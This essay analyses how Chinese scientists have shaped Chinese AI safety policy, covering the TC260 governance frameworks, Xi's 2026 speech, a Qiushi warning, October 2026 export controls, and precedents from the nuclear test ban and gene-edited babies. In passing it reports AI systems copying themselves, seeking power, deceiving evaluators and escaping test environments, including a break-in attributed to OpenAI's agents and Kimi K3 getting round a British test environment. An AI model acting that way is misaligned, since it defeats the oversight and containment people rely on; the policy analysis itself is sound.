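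In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Chinese scientists had been asking for better safeguards for years, but the image is a common one, so the only evidence that they influenced the speech is that they asked first. Ding presented safety as a way to go faster, much as Zhou Bowen does when he asks for safety research to catch up with AI capabilities. Taken literally, the comparison also implies that developers without adequate safeguards should slow down, but no Chinese rule requires this for AI training.

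### Loss of control in the three frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which TC260 issues each September, are the clearest record of how official thinking has changed. The table compares the first two versions, drawing on a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

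| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How loss of control begins | Nobody can rule it out for future AI | A sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence |
| What the AI then does | Obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power | Acquires resources, copies itself, seeks power |
| What is at stake | AI competes with people for control | Human survival and development, according to an expert commentary on the CAC's website |
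| What to do about it | General principles and countermeasures | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
| Weapons | AI might help malicious people obtain nuclear or biochemical knowledge | Developers should keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training |

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. In a statement that month, which MIRI quotes, TC260 said it saw a trend towards recursive self-improvement, which two years earlier it had treated only as a danger that could not be ruled out.

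The frameworks use wording close to the scientists'. Self-copying and power seeking are the first two items on the list of red lines that Yao, Xue Lan and others signed in Beijing in March 2024, six months before version 1.0. But TC260 had already warned companies about self-copying models in its tests for generative AI, so the committee may have reused its own text. The frameworks also mention self-awareness, which is not on the Beijing list. That concern is closer to the fear of the network security specialist Fang Binxing, who wrote in 2020 about machines defending a right to survive.

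The frameworks show expert involvement more clearly in how they were drafted. The state's cyber emergency centre organised the work on version 2.0, and the acknowledgments name government-linked technical bodies, leading laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. A group this broad includes people who worry about catastrophe and others who mainly want workable standards. Its advice on open-weight models suggests a compromise. The drafters warned that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the only remedy they proposed was better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying.

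None of the frameworks is binding, though officials can turn parts of one into standards quickly. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. A regulator could one day attach a release restriction to the highest grade. By October 2025, however, circuit breakers were still only a recommendation. The standards from this process that had taken effect included those on labelling AI-generated content, a subject close to the Party's older concern with what people read and watch.

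Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was aimed mainly at a domestic audience, which makes its stronger wording better evidence of Chinese priorities than diplomatic wording would be. The first two frameworks did come with official English translations, and version 1.0 was meant to carry out Xi's international governance initiative. But the CAC released version 2.0 at its domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly, where China promoted a plan for spreading AI. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that the new version brought existential risks "into policy considerations".

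### Xi's speech in Shanghai

At the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi said AI should "always remain under human control" and called for close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks, Reuters reports. Those terms closely match version 1.0 of the framework, which sorted risks into inherent, application and derivative ones. Geopolitechs places the extreme case of AI developing self-awareness beyond human control in the derivative group. Xi's speechwriters may well have drawn on the framework or on the officials who wrote it.

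That would give scientists an indirect route to Xi, through a technical committee. Xi also influenced the framework's drafters, who were carrying out his 2023 initiative. That initiative had repeated the words of Xue Lan's committee. By 2026 officials and experts had been borrowing each other's language for five years, so a phrase in a speech is no longer evidence of who persuaded whom.

State media read the speech optimistically. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a long article in the Party tabloid Global Times, quoted Xi's hope that AI would become "a mighty force that increases the well-being of humanity". Under a heading about building governance through strength at home, it celebrated Moonshot's Kimi K3, the world's largest open model at 2.8 trillion parameters. Many safety experts want developers to delay open release more than any other step,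 so an official who relied on this article would not have thought that Xi wanted companies to slow down.

### The *Qiushi* warning

*Qiushi* published its warning in mid-November 2026, a few days before Xi received Trump in Shenzhen. According to jacquesthibs's summary, the article said that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan judged that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk, but this does not show where the idea came from.

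Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and their co-authors wrote about an intelligence explosion in 2021. In January 2026, Zeng Yi set out the problem of misaligned goals in an interview published by the Party's newspaper (People's Daily, 2026). He argued that training AI on human feedback, the usual way to instil human values, would probably fail with superintelligence. He wanted an international body with the power to act, and said it was better to slow down slightly and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush humanity into a danger from which it could not recover. In February, China Daily published an English version in its opinion pages, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline.

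*Qiushi* raised the danger Zeng describes but did not repeat his advice to slow down. Its term for that danger, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is ambiguous, because some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst", which could mean fast and welcome progress. The phrase "threaten human survival" is harder to read as mild. The warning may also have had a diplomatic purpose, since publishing it just before a summit can signal to a foreign government that China is ready to talk.

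Other *Qiushi* articles that year had different emphases. In the tenth issue, published in May, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, discussed the competitive landscape of AI and presented faster development as a strategic question for China. In a mid-July commentary, Wen Ping (a pen name) described AI as a strategic technology leading a new industrial transformation, and asked how it could always remain a human tool. Together, the three articles suggest that the Party wants to develop AI quickly and keep it under control, and that its journal has become much more explicit about what failure would mean.

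Less authoritative state media dismiss the idea that fear will lead to restraint. In late November, a New York Times opinion article predicted that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* compared the prediction to fiction and called Chinese debate more "clear-eyed" than American debate. Neither Global Times nor *Qiushi*, which ranks far above it, told companies to hold back.

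### A lower ranking and a missing law

CAICT was less worried in November 2025, giving loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Ranking risks by likelihood can mislead when the harms differ greatly in size. Suppose that in a given year fraud is certain to cause 10 units of harm, while loss of control has a 1 percent chance of causing 5,000. The expected harm from loss of control is then 50 units, five times that from fraud.

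According to ChinAI, which translated part of it, CAICT's governance report for 2025 had four authors, from CAICT, the industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry. The report listed failures of value alignment among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models. Meanwhile, CAICT's tests had narrowed. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, included questions on whether a model seeks power or is hostile to humanity. Its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, where a model invents facts. CAICT broadened its tests again in 2026, but the episode shows how easily a concern about frontier AI can disappear from an institution's routine work, even after officials have accepted it in principle.

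China also has no general AI law. Two groups of legal scholars included extreme risks in their draft laws, but the drafts do not say how much priority those risks should get, and they will have no force unless the state adopts them. Reuters reported that Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation. Research comes well before a bill, and a diplomat at the UN has reason to make the process sound fast.

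Geopolitechs observed in September 2025 that scholars were still debating AI governance intensely, but the government had become much more cautious and many of these discussions seemed to have little effect on policy. The CAC had not rushed to add binding laws after its generative AI rules and was relying on TC260's yearly frameworks instead. This favours experts who write standards over those who draft laws, and it means that most of the experts' influence is on documents that companies can ignore.

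The most recent demand for faster legislation came from Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's intelligence agencies. In November 2026 he wrote a front-page article in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he complained that institutions were lagging behind technology and wanted new laws on AI, data security and biotechnology. The AI dangers he named were deepfakes, manipulation of people's thinking and biased algorithms. His main proposal was a national network that would use AI to detect threats. If Beijing writes an AI law for Fu's reasons, it will be a law about state security, though the scientists could still add a clause on loss of control, as the sociologists did for delivery riders.

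### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which involve AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The ministries invited comments until 15 November, and CNews's *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026) cites a Reuters source who thought approval could come by the end of the year.

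The commerce ministry gave safety as a reason for China's planned AI export controls. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that the controls would protect the "safety and controllability" of the technology and help to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The spokesperson also cited the risk that non-state actors could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems.

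Parts of the draft fit that explanation. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would bar companies from exporting AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and replicating itself. In their Beijing list, the scientists had named autonomous cyberattacks and self-copying as red lines. If the ministries adopt the draft, versions of both red lines would appear in Chinese law for the first time, though only as limits on exports.

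The rest fits less well. A frontier model would need an export licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the top-ten ranking could be based on overall performance, number of uses, training efficiency or even safety, so a model could need a licence because it is one of the ten safest in the world. Popularity and efficient training make a model valuable to China without making it dangerous. ChinaTalk therefore groups the frontier-model controls with those that mainly protect intellectual property, and the cyber controls with those that mainly protect state security.

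The computing threshold matches those in a 2023 American executive order and California's frontier AI law, both written with safety in mind. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu held back because of its hacking abilities, is below that threshold with 753 billion parameters, so the draft would cover it because of its rank or its cyber abilities.

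The exemptions reveal more about the motive for the controls than the thresholds do. dpa-AFX's *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and software connections. Safety could justify that exemption, because the company keeps control of the model. Automatic licences for open-source exports are harder to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a model once it is released. Colville considers it an open question whether such licences would be more than paperwork. The controls also would not cover a dangerous model that a company offered only inside China, where a criminal could use it against Chinese targets.

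Safety is one reason for the controls, and the main one for a few items, but it does not explain the package as a whole. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, and ChinaTalk describes the list as a store of technologies that give China leverage over other countries. The new draft also covers solar panels, gene therapies and translation systems for minority languages.

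Chinese experts warned about non-state actors before the commerce ministry did. In March 2026 Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection of papers on the subject after dialogues in Munich with the American think tank Brookings and a mediation group, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. A month later Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the London statement, which warned of unprecedented risk to critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua AIR. But the minister for state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about threats to critical information infrastructure on 13 September, blaming American models. The commerce ministry's wording could have come from the experts or from Chen.

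The draft already has one binding effect. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting the listed technologies. In *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the law firm Akin confirmed on 20 November that this duty was in effect, though its scope was still unsettled. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue. On the registration form, companies are asked who will receive the technology, what it will be used for, and whether it is secret. They do not appear to be asked for safety test results.

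Nineteen days after registration began, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of a model well above the two-trillion threshold. The interim system did not prevent the release, whether or not Moonshot had to register.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Priority | Wording | Drafting | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision, July 2024 | Yes | No | Not shown | On ministries only |
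| Ding at Davos, January 2025 | Yes | No | Not shown | None |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Yes | Partly | Yes, through institutions | None |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes, through institutions | None; some standards follow |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Yes | Probably | Likely, since Zhou Bowen chairs TC260's AI safety group | None |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Yes | Partly, by way of the framework | Not shown | None on companies |
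| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, if the term means "explosion" | Not shown | None |
| Export registration, October 2026 | Yes | Partly | Not shown | On exporters |

Every text passes the priority test, which is a reason to give that test little weight. The texts with the strongest language about human survival do not bind companies, and the only new duty on companies comes from a trade rule that has several other purposes.

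### Other explanations for the change in wording

Officials may have reacted to events abroad. This doesn't explain the earlier texts well, because the first two frameworks came out before the serious incidents of 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face is also less likely to have influenced Xi's speech than its timing suggests. It happened just before the Shanghai conference, but OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, after Xi had spoken. Incidents could have influenced *Qiushi* in November, by which time Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also got around a British test environment.

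Foreign writing is a more plausible influence, and its effect is harder to separate from that of the experts. CAICT cited a jailbreaking study from a German research centre and Stanford University's yearly AI Index. State media also carry American warnings directly. On 10 September, the Guangming Daily website ran a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig (2026), *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Officials could have learned the vocabulary without meeting a Chinese scientist. Still, someone in China had to vouch for it, and a warning from Zeng in People's Daily is harder to dismiss as foreign propaganda than one from Anthropic.

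The state's own security interests explain the binding measures best. The News International reported Chen Yixin's concern that AI posed an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. A government with these worries would restrict politically sensitive content, protect data, keep valuable technology at home and guard against cyberattacks, and China has done or proposed each of these. A government persuaded mainly by Yao and Zeng would also examine large training runs inside Chinese laboratories, but no rule requires that.

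These explanations can all be true. Scientists and foreign writers seem to have supplied much of the language, while the security services and economic ministries had more influence over what became compulsory. The scientists' best practical chance to influence policy is where their concerns overlap with those of officials. Both Yao and Chen, for example, worry about a model that can escape its test environment and attack a power grid.

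### The level that binding rules have reached

When a chatbot fails the CAC's content tests, China already delays or limits its release, which is the second level of restraint. For catastrophic risk, companies' duties reach only the first level.

Chinese domestic policy comes closest to the experts' concerns in joint guidelines on AI agents that the CAC issued in May 2026. According to Reuters, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, a phrase that covers an agent emptying the wrong bank account as well as one resisting shutdown. Officials usually cannot punish a breach unless standards or ministry rules support the guidelines. Chinese standards also allow but do not require companies to commission outside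 safety assessments.

Export registration is firmer because it is already compulsory, but it requires only reporting, not testing. If the ministries approve their draft, the ban on exporting self-replicating and highly capable hacking systems would be China's first binding rule at the second level aimed partly at catastrophic misuse. It would cover only exports, so a company could still train such a system and use it inside China.

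No binding Chinese rule is known to reach the third level by capping or pausing training, or the fourth by accepting verified international limits.

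## Earlier cases in which Chinese scientists argued for restraint

In 1996 China stopped testing nuclear weapons, and since 2021 its criminal law has punished anyone who implants a gene-edited human embryo. Chinese scientists had a part in both changes. Most nuclear weapons designers wanted to delay a test ban, though some discussed its terms with American colleagues. Within about two days of the news of the first gene-edited babies, more than a hundred scientists demanded new laws. Both cases show that restraint is possible in China, but two are too few to estimate how often such efforts succeed.

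### Weapons scientists and the nuclear test ban

China carried out 45 nuclear tests between October 1964 and July 1996. Its weapons designers worked at the Ninth Academy, China's counterpart to the US laboratory at Los Alamos. In their best-documented attempt to influence policy, they appealed for more tests.

In 1986 Deng Jiaxian, often called the father of China's hydrogen bomb, was dying of cancer when he called two colleagues, Yu Min and Hu Side, to his hospital bed to write a report to the Party's Central Committee. The Soviet Union had paused its tests and was pressing the United States to agree to a ban. According to Ray (2015), in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, the three warned that the other nuclear powers might soon need no more tests and would then agree to a ban. They argued that China had to test faster to finish a smaller warhead in time. They used personal contacts to get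 the report to Deng Xiaoping, and the Central Committee approved it and paid for the work. From 1990 to 1996 China carried out 11 tests, most likely to develop lighter warheads for new missiles.

Some weapons scientists argued for restraint over the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and does less damage through blast. In 1977 the physicist Huang Zuqia argued that it had limited military use. Liu Huaqiu, who worked on testing the warhead, wrote an internal study of it in 1979 and argued publicly in 1988 that China did not need it. He thought the bomb contradicted China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, made little sense on the thinly populated Soviet border, and cost more than precision-guided weapons that would be more useful. But he wanted China to master the technology and keep it in reserve.

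China successfully tested a neutron bomb on 29 September 1988, and Ray found no evidence that it ever deployed one. Liu had advised this course, but he may not have been the reason for it. The weapon's main champion, General Zhang Aiping, had retired from the Central Committee and the Party's military commission in 1985, and the Soviet threat had eased. An AI developer that followed Liu's advice would build a dangerous model but not release it, which is restraint at the second level.

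#### Meetings with American scientists

The weapons laboratories also employed some of China's arms control specialists. One of the Ninth Academy's institutes in Beijing ran a programme that studied verification and the spread of nuclear weapons, sent members to conferences abroad and invited foreign experts. Its head was Hu Side, who had helped write the 1986 report and was now the academy's deputy director.

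In June 1993 Hu hosted six American specialists, and about 25 Chinese experts attended. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the American environmental group that sponsored the visit, summarised the Chinese position in its report *The Comprehensive Test Ban*. The Chinese side argued that the United States should stop testing first and without conditions, because it had carried out about 1,000 tests and China 38. China might stop by a fixed date, perhaps September 1996, if every nuclear power promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The Chinese scientists needed a few more tests to finish work on safer explosives, and they were unsure they could finish by then.

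One of the Chinese scientists asked how anyone could trust a nuclear weapon after decades without a test. Ray Kidder, retired from an American weapons laboratory, replied that American test records showed the designs were robust. The physicist Richard Garwin added that a country with a small arsenal could rebuild its old designs, even if each copy lasted only ten years. China's arsenal was small, so the scientists could use this answer at home against the claim that testing had to continue, though there is no public record of whether they did.

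The IDAIS meetings on AI safety are similarly small and unofficial, but few of the participants would have to obey or enforce a limit on AI, whereas Hu helped run the programme that a ban would constrain. Hu also asked the Americans to keep the discussion out of the newspapers. The American organisers said that Chinese participants' views had appeared in the US press before and dismayed officials in Beijing.

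#### How China came to sign

Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994. Gill and Medeiros describe the argument in Beijing in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000). The military and the weapons laboratories said that China was "not technically ready" for a ban, though they did not reject one outright. They feared that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests and might build missile defences, which could leave China unable to retaliate after an attack.

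The Foreign Ministry wanted to sign the nuclear test ban treaty. It argued that China's image as a responsible power was at stake, and that a ban would encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further and give China peaceful conditions for economic growth. Some people in the military also expected a ban. Zou Yunhua, an officer on China's negotiating team, wrote in 1994 that it was inevitable.

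China continued nuclear testing during the talks, conducting six tests in 25 months, about twice its usual rate. In October 1994 a senior Foreign Ministry official told reporters that China needed a little more testing "so no one will try to blackmail us", according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Chinese negotiators also insisted on an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Gill and Medeiros think this demand and others probably slowed the talks and gave the laboratories more time.

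In June 1996 China dropped the exception and promised to stop testing after one more explosion, The Christian Science Monitor's *Test-Ban Hopes* reported. China announced its moratorium on 29 July, in a statement that praised the weapons scientists and soldiers at length. It signed the treaty on 24 September, the first day it was open for signature.

#### Learning, adaptation and outside pressure

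In a 1996 article, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston framed the debate over China's change of policy as "learning versus adaptation". A government learns when it changes its mind about what makes it safe, for example by concluding that shared limits protect it better than more weapons. It adapts when it keeps its old beliefs but changes its behaviour because the old behaviour has become too damaging.

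Most of the evidence on the test ban points to adaptation. Gill and Medeiros found that the Foreign Ministry won the argument by appealing to national interest, without persuading the leadership to adopt a more cooperative view of security. Johnston also examined the social side of such decisions. In Ray's summary, China cared about its status, so both praise and condemnation helped draw it into international agreements.

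Gill and Medeiros emphasize outside pressure most. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had frozen its grants to China in 1995 in protest, and people in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan demonstrated outside Chinese embassies. A former Chinese negotiator wrote in China Daily (2014) that the United States had also "exerted great pressure" on China. Gill and Medeiros conclude that China was much less inclined to cooperate on arms control without international consensus or pressure.

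This pressure was persuasion backed by diplomatic and economic penalties. The United States had not tested since September 1992 and was urging China to stop too. The test ban therefore fits the conditional view better than the self-restraint view, and it does not show whether China would have stopped if the United States had halted its own tests without pressing China to do the same.

Other accounts give more weight to China's progress on nuclear weapons. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 column in The Japan Times, assumes that China signed the test ban treaty because it expected a technical breakthrough that would let it suspend tests. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford University report sympathetic to Beijing, mentions China's need for peace while its economy grew, but also says that China already had an effective nuclear force.

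China gave up the ability to prove new warhead designs by exploding them. Gill and Medeiros call the treaty its first multilateral agreement to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions, which is restraint at the fourth level. But China had already secured a great deal:

- It had mastered the neutron bomb and smaller warheads, the government said in 1999.
- It could still build more weapons. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, also from 1996, Johnston judged that it had the technical capacity to expand its nuclear forces two to three times.
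- It could still improve its missiles, and Arnett, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, considered delivery systems more important than warheads by then.
- It had insisted that the treaty take full legal effect only once every state able to test had joined. India refused to sign, and in 2010 China's Foreign Ministry was still promising to work towards ratification.

The rush to test after 1986 therefore made the ban easier to accept ten years later. In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu (2025) argues that China's arms control tradition as a whole similarly puts military modernisation ahead of reassuring rivals. If Chinese leaders treated AI the same way, the prospect of an international limit could lead them to speed up development before accepting it.

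### The gene-edited babies

On 25 November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. An international summit on human gene editing was about to open in Hong Kong. He had used CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA, to alter a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Science News' *Chinese scientists raise ethical questions with first gene-edited babies* reported swift condemnation.

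Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting edited embryos (Library of Congress, 2018). But they relied on ethics committees at the researchers' own institutions. Shepherd and Ruwitch (2018) reported in *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims* that a hospital linked to He Jiankui's work suggested someone had forged the ethical approval.

By 27 November more than 120 Chinese scientists had signed an open letter that called the CRISPR babies experiment "crazy" and urged regulators to pass laws, investigate fully and publish the findings. They objected to the danger and to the damage to Chinese science. According to BioCentury's *Chinese researchers rebuke scientist for CRISPR babies* (2018), they called the experiment a "huge blow" to its global reputation. Scientists who had followed the rules feared that they would share the blame, so foreign opinion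 mattered even before any foreign government acted.

The state quickly took the same side. A vice-minister of science said that He Jiankui had blatantly broken Chinese law. In 2019 the health ministry drafted rules requiring researchers to get its approval, legislators added human genes and embryos to a draft of the civil code, and the government set up a national ethics committee for science and technology. At the end of that year a court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The scientists had asked for an investigation and new laws, and officials chose his punishment.

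Legislators took longer to change the criminal law. They considered a draft amendment in June 2020 and adopted it on 26 December, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China*. From 1 March 2021, implanting an edited or cloned human embryo could bring up to seven years in prison. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *China to Criminalize Human Genetic Resources Violations*, called the clause an "obvious countermeasure" to the scandal.

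The scientists had asked for such a law 27 months before it took effect, but the available accounts do not show whether any of them helped write it. The legislature's legal commission drafted the amendment, which was already in its plans for 2019. The Covid-19 pandemic then made biosecurity more urgent, according to China Justice Observer's *Public Health, Biosecurity and Amendment XI to China's Criminal Law* (2021). As with the rules on delivery riders, the state included the experts' concern in a larger measure that it wanted for other reasons.

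Broader ethics rules followed in March 2022, when China issued its first comprehensive guideline on ethics in science. Xi had said in 2021 that technology could be a source of risk and that China should improve its laws and ethical reviews (South China Morning Post, *China's new bioethics guideline 'most comprehensive' since He Jiankui gene-edited baby scandal*). In July 2024 the science ministry went further with a guideline that banned clinical research on editing human eggs, sperm or embryos (Caixin, *China Explicitly Bans Editing DNA of Human Reproductive Cells*, 2024).

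These rules stopped only one use of gene editing, so a scientist could support them without giving up a research programme. The letter's signatories also had a professional interest in separating their own work from He's.

### How the conditions compare with advanced AI

| Condition | Nuclear testing, to 1996 | Implanting edited embryos, from 2018 | Advanced AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial stakes | Almost none in testing itself | Small, since the practice was already prohibited | Very large, for companies and for the state's growth plans |
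| Military value | High | None evident | Possibly very high |
| Visible incident | No single accident, but each test caused protests | Two babies and a scientist who could be named | A break-in by American AI agents; none known by a Chinese model outside a test |
| Foreign pressure | The other declared nuclear powers had stopped; Japan froze aid | Immediate condemnation and fear for China's reputation | Some Americans urge a slowdown, while the United States races and restricts chip exports |
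| Ease of checking | Good for large explosions, doubtful for very small ones | Moderate; clinics can be inspected, but He worked in secret | Poor; training leaves few outward signs and models are easy to copy |
| Leaders' prior interest | Decades of official support for disarmament | Guidelines already prohibited it | Leaders want rapid development and human control |
| Cost to China | No more tests, after it had secured its main designs | Little | Possibly its chance to catch up with the United States |

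The first problem with the arms control analogy is that nobody knows of a level of AI at which China could safely stop, especially if the leader's systems began to improve themselves. By contrast, a country with a small nuclear force can deter a much larger rival if some of its missiles would survive an attack. In 1993 the Chinese scientists told their visitors that China had never planned to match the United States or Russia.

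The comparison with nuclear testing also breaks down because more organisations would have to comply with limits on AI. A single state programme carried out China's nuclear tests, so one decision in Beijing could end them. Several competing companies train advanced AI, and some publish models that others can develop further. China's missile exports are a closer comparison, because companies earned money from them. In 1988 China privately assured Washington that it would stop exporting Silkworm missiles to Iran, and Chinese suppliers then helped Iran build its own version, according to Gill and Medeiros. They also quote an arms export official who thought raising funds for China's modernisation should come before the Foreign Ministry's concerns.

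A nuclear test ban is easier to check than a limit on AI training, because an explosion shakes the ground. A training run in a data centre produces no comparable signal, and Wu describes a high level of secrecy as part of China's arms control tradition. Even seismic evidence can be disputed. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that the test ban treaty's monitoring network had picked up two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. China called on Washington to recommit to the moratorium.

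It was easier for Chinese scientists to argue for restraint in gene editing than it is in AI. He Jiankui was one man who had broken existing guidelines, and his colleagues could condemn him without challenging any state priority. The companies that build advanced AI are among China's most admired, and the state wants their products used throughout the economy. AI scientists who demanded a halt would be opposing the mainstream of their own field.

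Punishment, the remedy in the gene-editing case, also requires that someone be left to punish. A prison sentence can deter the next doctor but cannot reverse a catastrophe, so restraint on AI has to work before the harm occurs. The AI ethics committees that China ordered in April 2026 rely on the kind of internal review that failed to stop He. The speed of the open letter is a better precedent. Biologists had their demands ready within two days of an incident in China, and officials were already working on legislation that could include them.

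## How US behaviour changes what Chinese experts can achieve

The United States has not stopped racing, so evidence of what Chinese experts could achieve if it did has to come from smaller changes in American behaviour. American company heads have proposed a slowdown, American officials have opened, dropped and reopened talks on AI safety, and Washington has loosened one chip restriction while tightening others. Each change raised or lowered the pressure on China, and the Chinese response gives some idea of what a larger change might do.

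### Chinese reactions to American calls for a slowdown

A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and on 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also wanted a slower pace. Chinese state media attacked the idea within two days. CNA reports that the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. China Daily, an official English-language newspaper, called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

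On 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised the rivals' proposal, saying that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition served nobody's interests. The next day, when reporters asked him about AI experts' warnings, he accepted that AI posed a danger. According to The Free Press Journal, he called for countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and said that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should lead.

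These reactions are weak evidence of whether China would accept restraint on equal terms, because Amodei did not offer equal terms. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times report, cites his condition that democracies should slow down only as far as they can while keeping their lead over China. Suppose American laboratories are nine months ahead. On Amodei's terms, they could use some of that lead for safety work while chip controls kept Chinese laboratories from closing the gap. China would be safer but would stay in second place. A Chinese official could reject that offer and still accept a limit that treated both countries alike.

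The Chinese experts in Chen's report objected on similar grounds. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, said AI governance should not become a tool for locking in technological advantages. He also warned that a winner-takes-all race would leave the major powers without the basic coordination they need to keep up with the technology. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said the United States would not constrain China's progress. Xin's argument leaves much more room for joint limits than Ma's does.

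None of them named terms on which China would slow down, and a Party newspaper chose whom to quote. Other Chinese scientists have objected to slowing down at all, as Gao Wen and Gong Ke did in December. The September reactions therefore support the claim that Beijing rejects restraint designed by its rivals, but they do not show that it would accept any other kind.

Chinese officials also had reason to doubt that the United States would slow down. On 14 September President Trump compared the warnings about AI to a "global warming scam" and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The US government was therefore rejecting a proposal that the heads of its own country's companies had made to China.

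The two countries are closer in their views of the dangers themselves. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently. On the day China Daily attacked the "coordinated play", China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The analyst Poe Zhao, interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, notes that the framework covers models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, and that it asks developers to validate safety during training.

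Amodei proposes a different remedy, in which independent evaluators work inside laboratories with continuing access to training. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service, but no outside evaluator has an ongoing role inside a Chinese laboratory. The framework is only guidance, and its drafters must have written most of it before Amodei's essay appeared, so it was not a response to him.

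### What the two governments have agreed

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted US export controls lifted.

Julian Gewirtz, who handled China at the US National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave American officials "the cold shoulder" on AI safety. Chinese officials disliked holding talks while competition was intensifying, and resented the export controls. They agreed after seeing that the world expected leadership from both powers and that talking had few downsides for them.

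In November 2024 the US and Chinese governments agreed that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing that agreement, whereas the Carnegie Endowment thinks the talks failed to make meaningful progress. Both can be right, since the agreement came after the talks and neither government wanted to hand control of nuclear weapons to a machine anyway.

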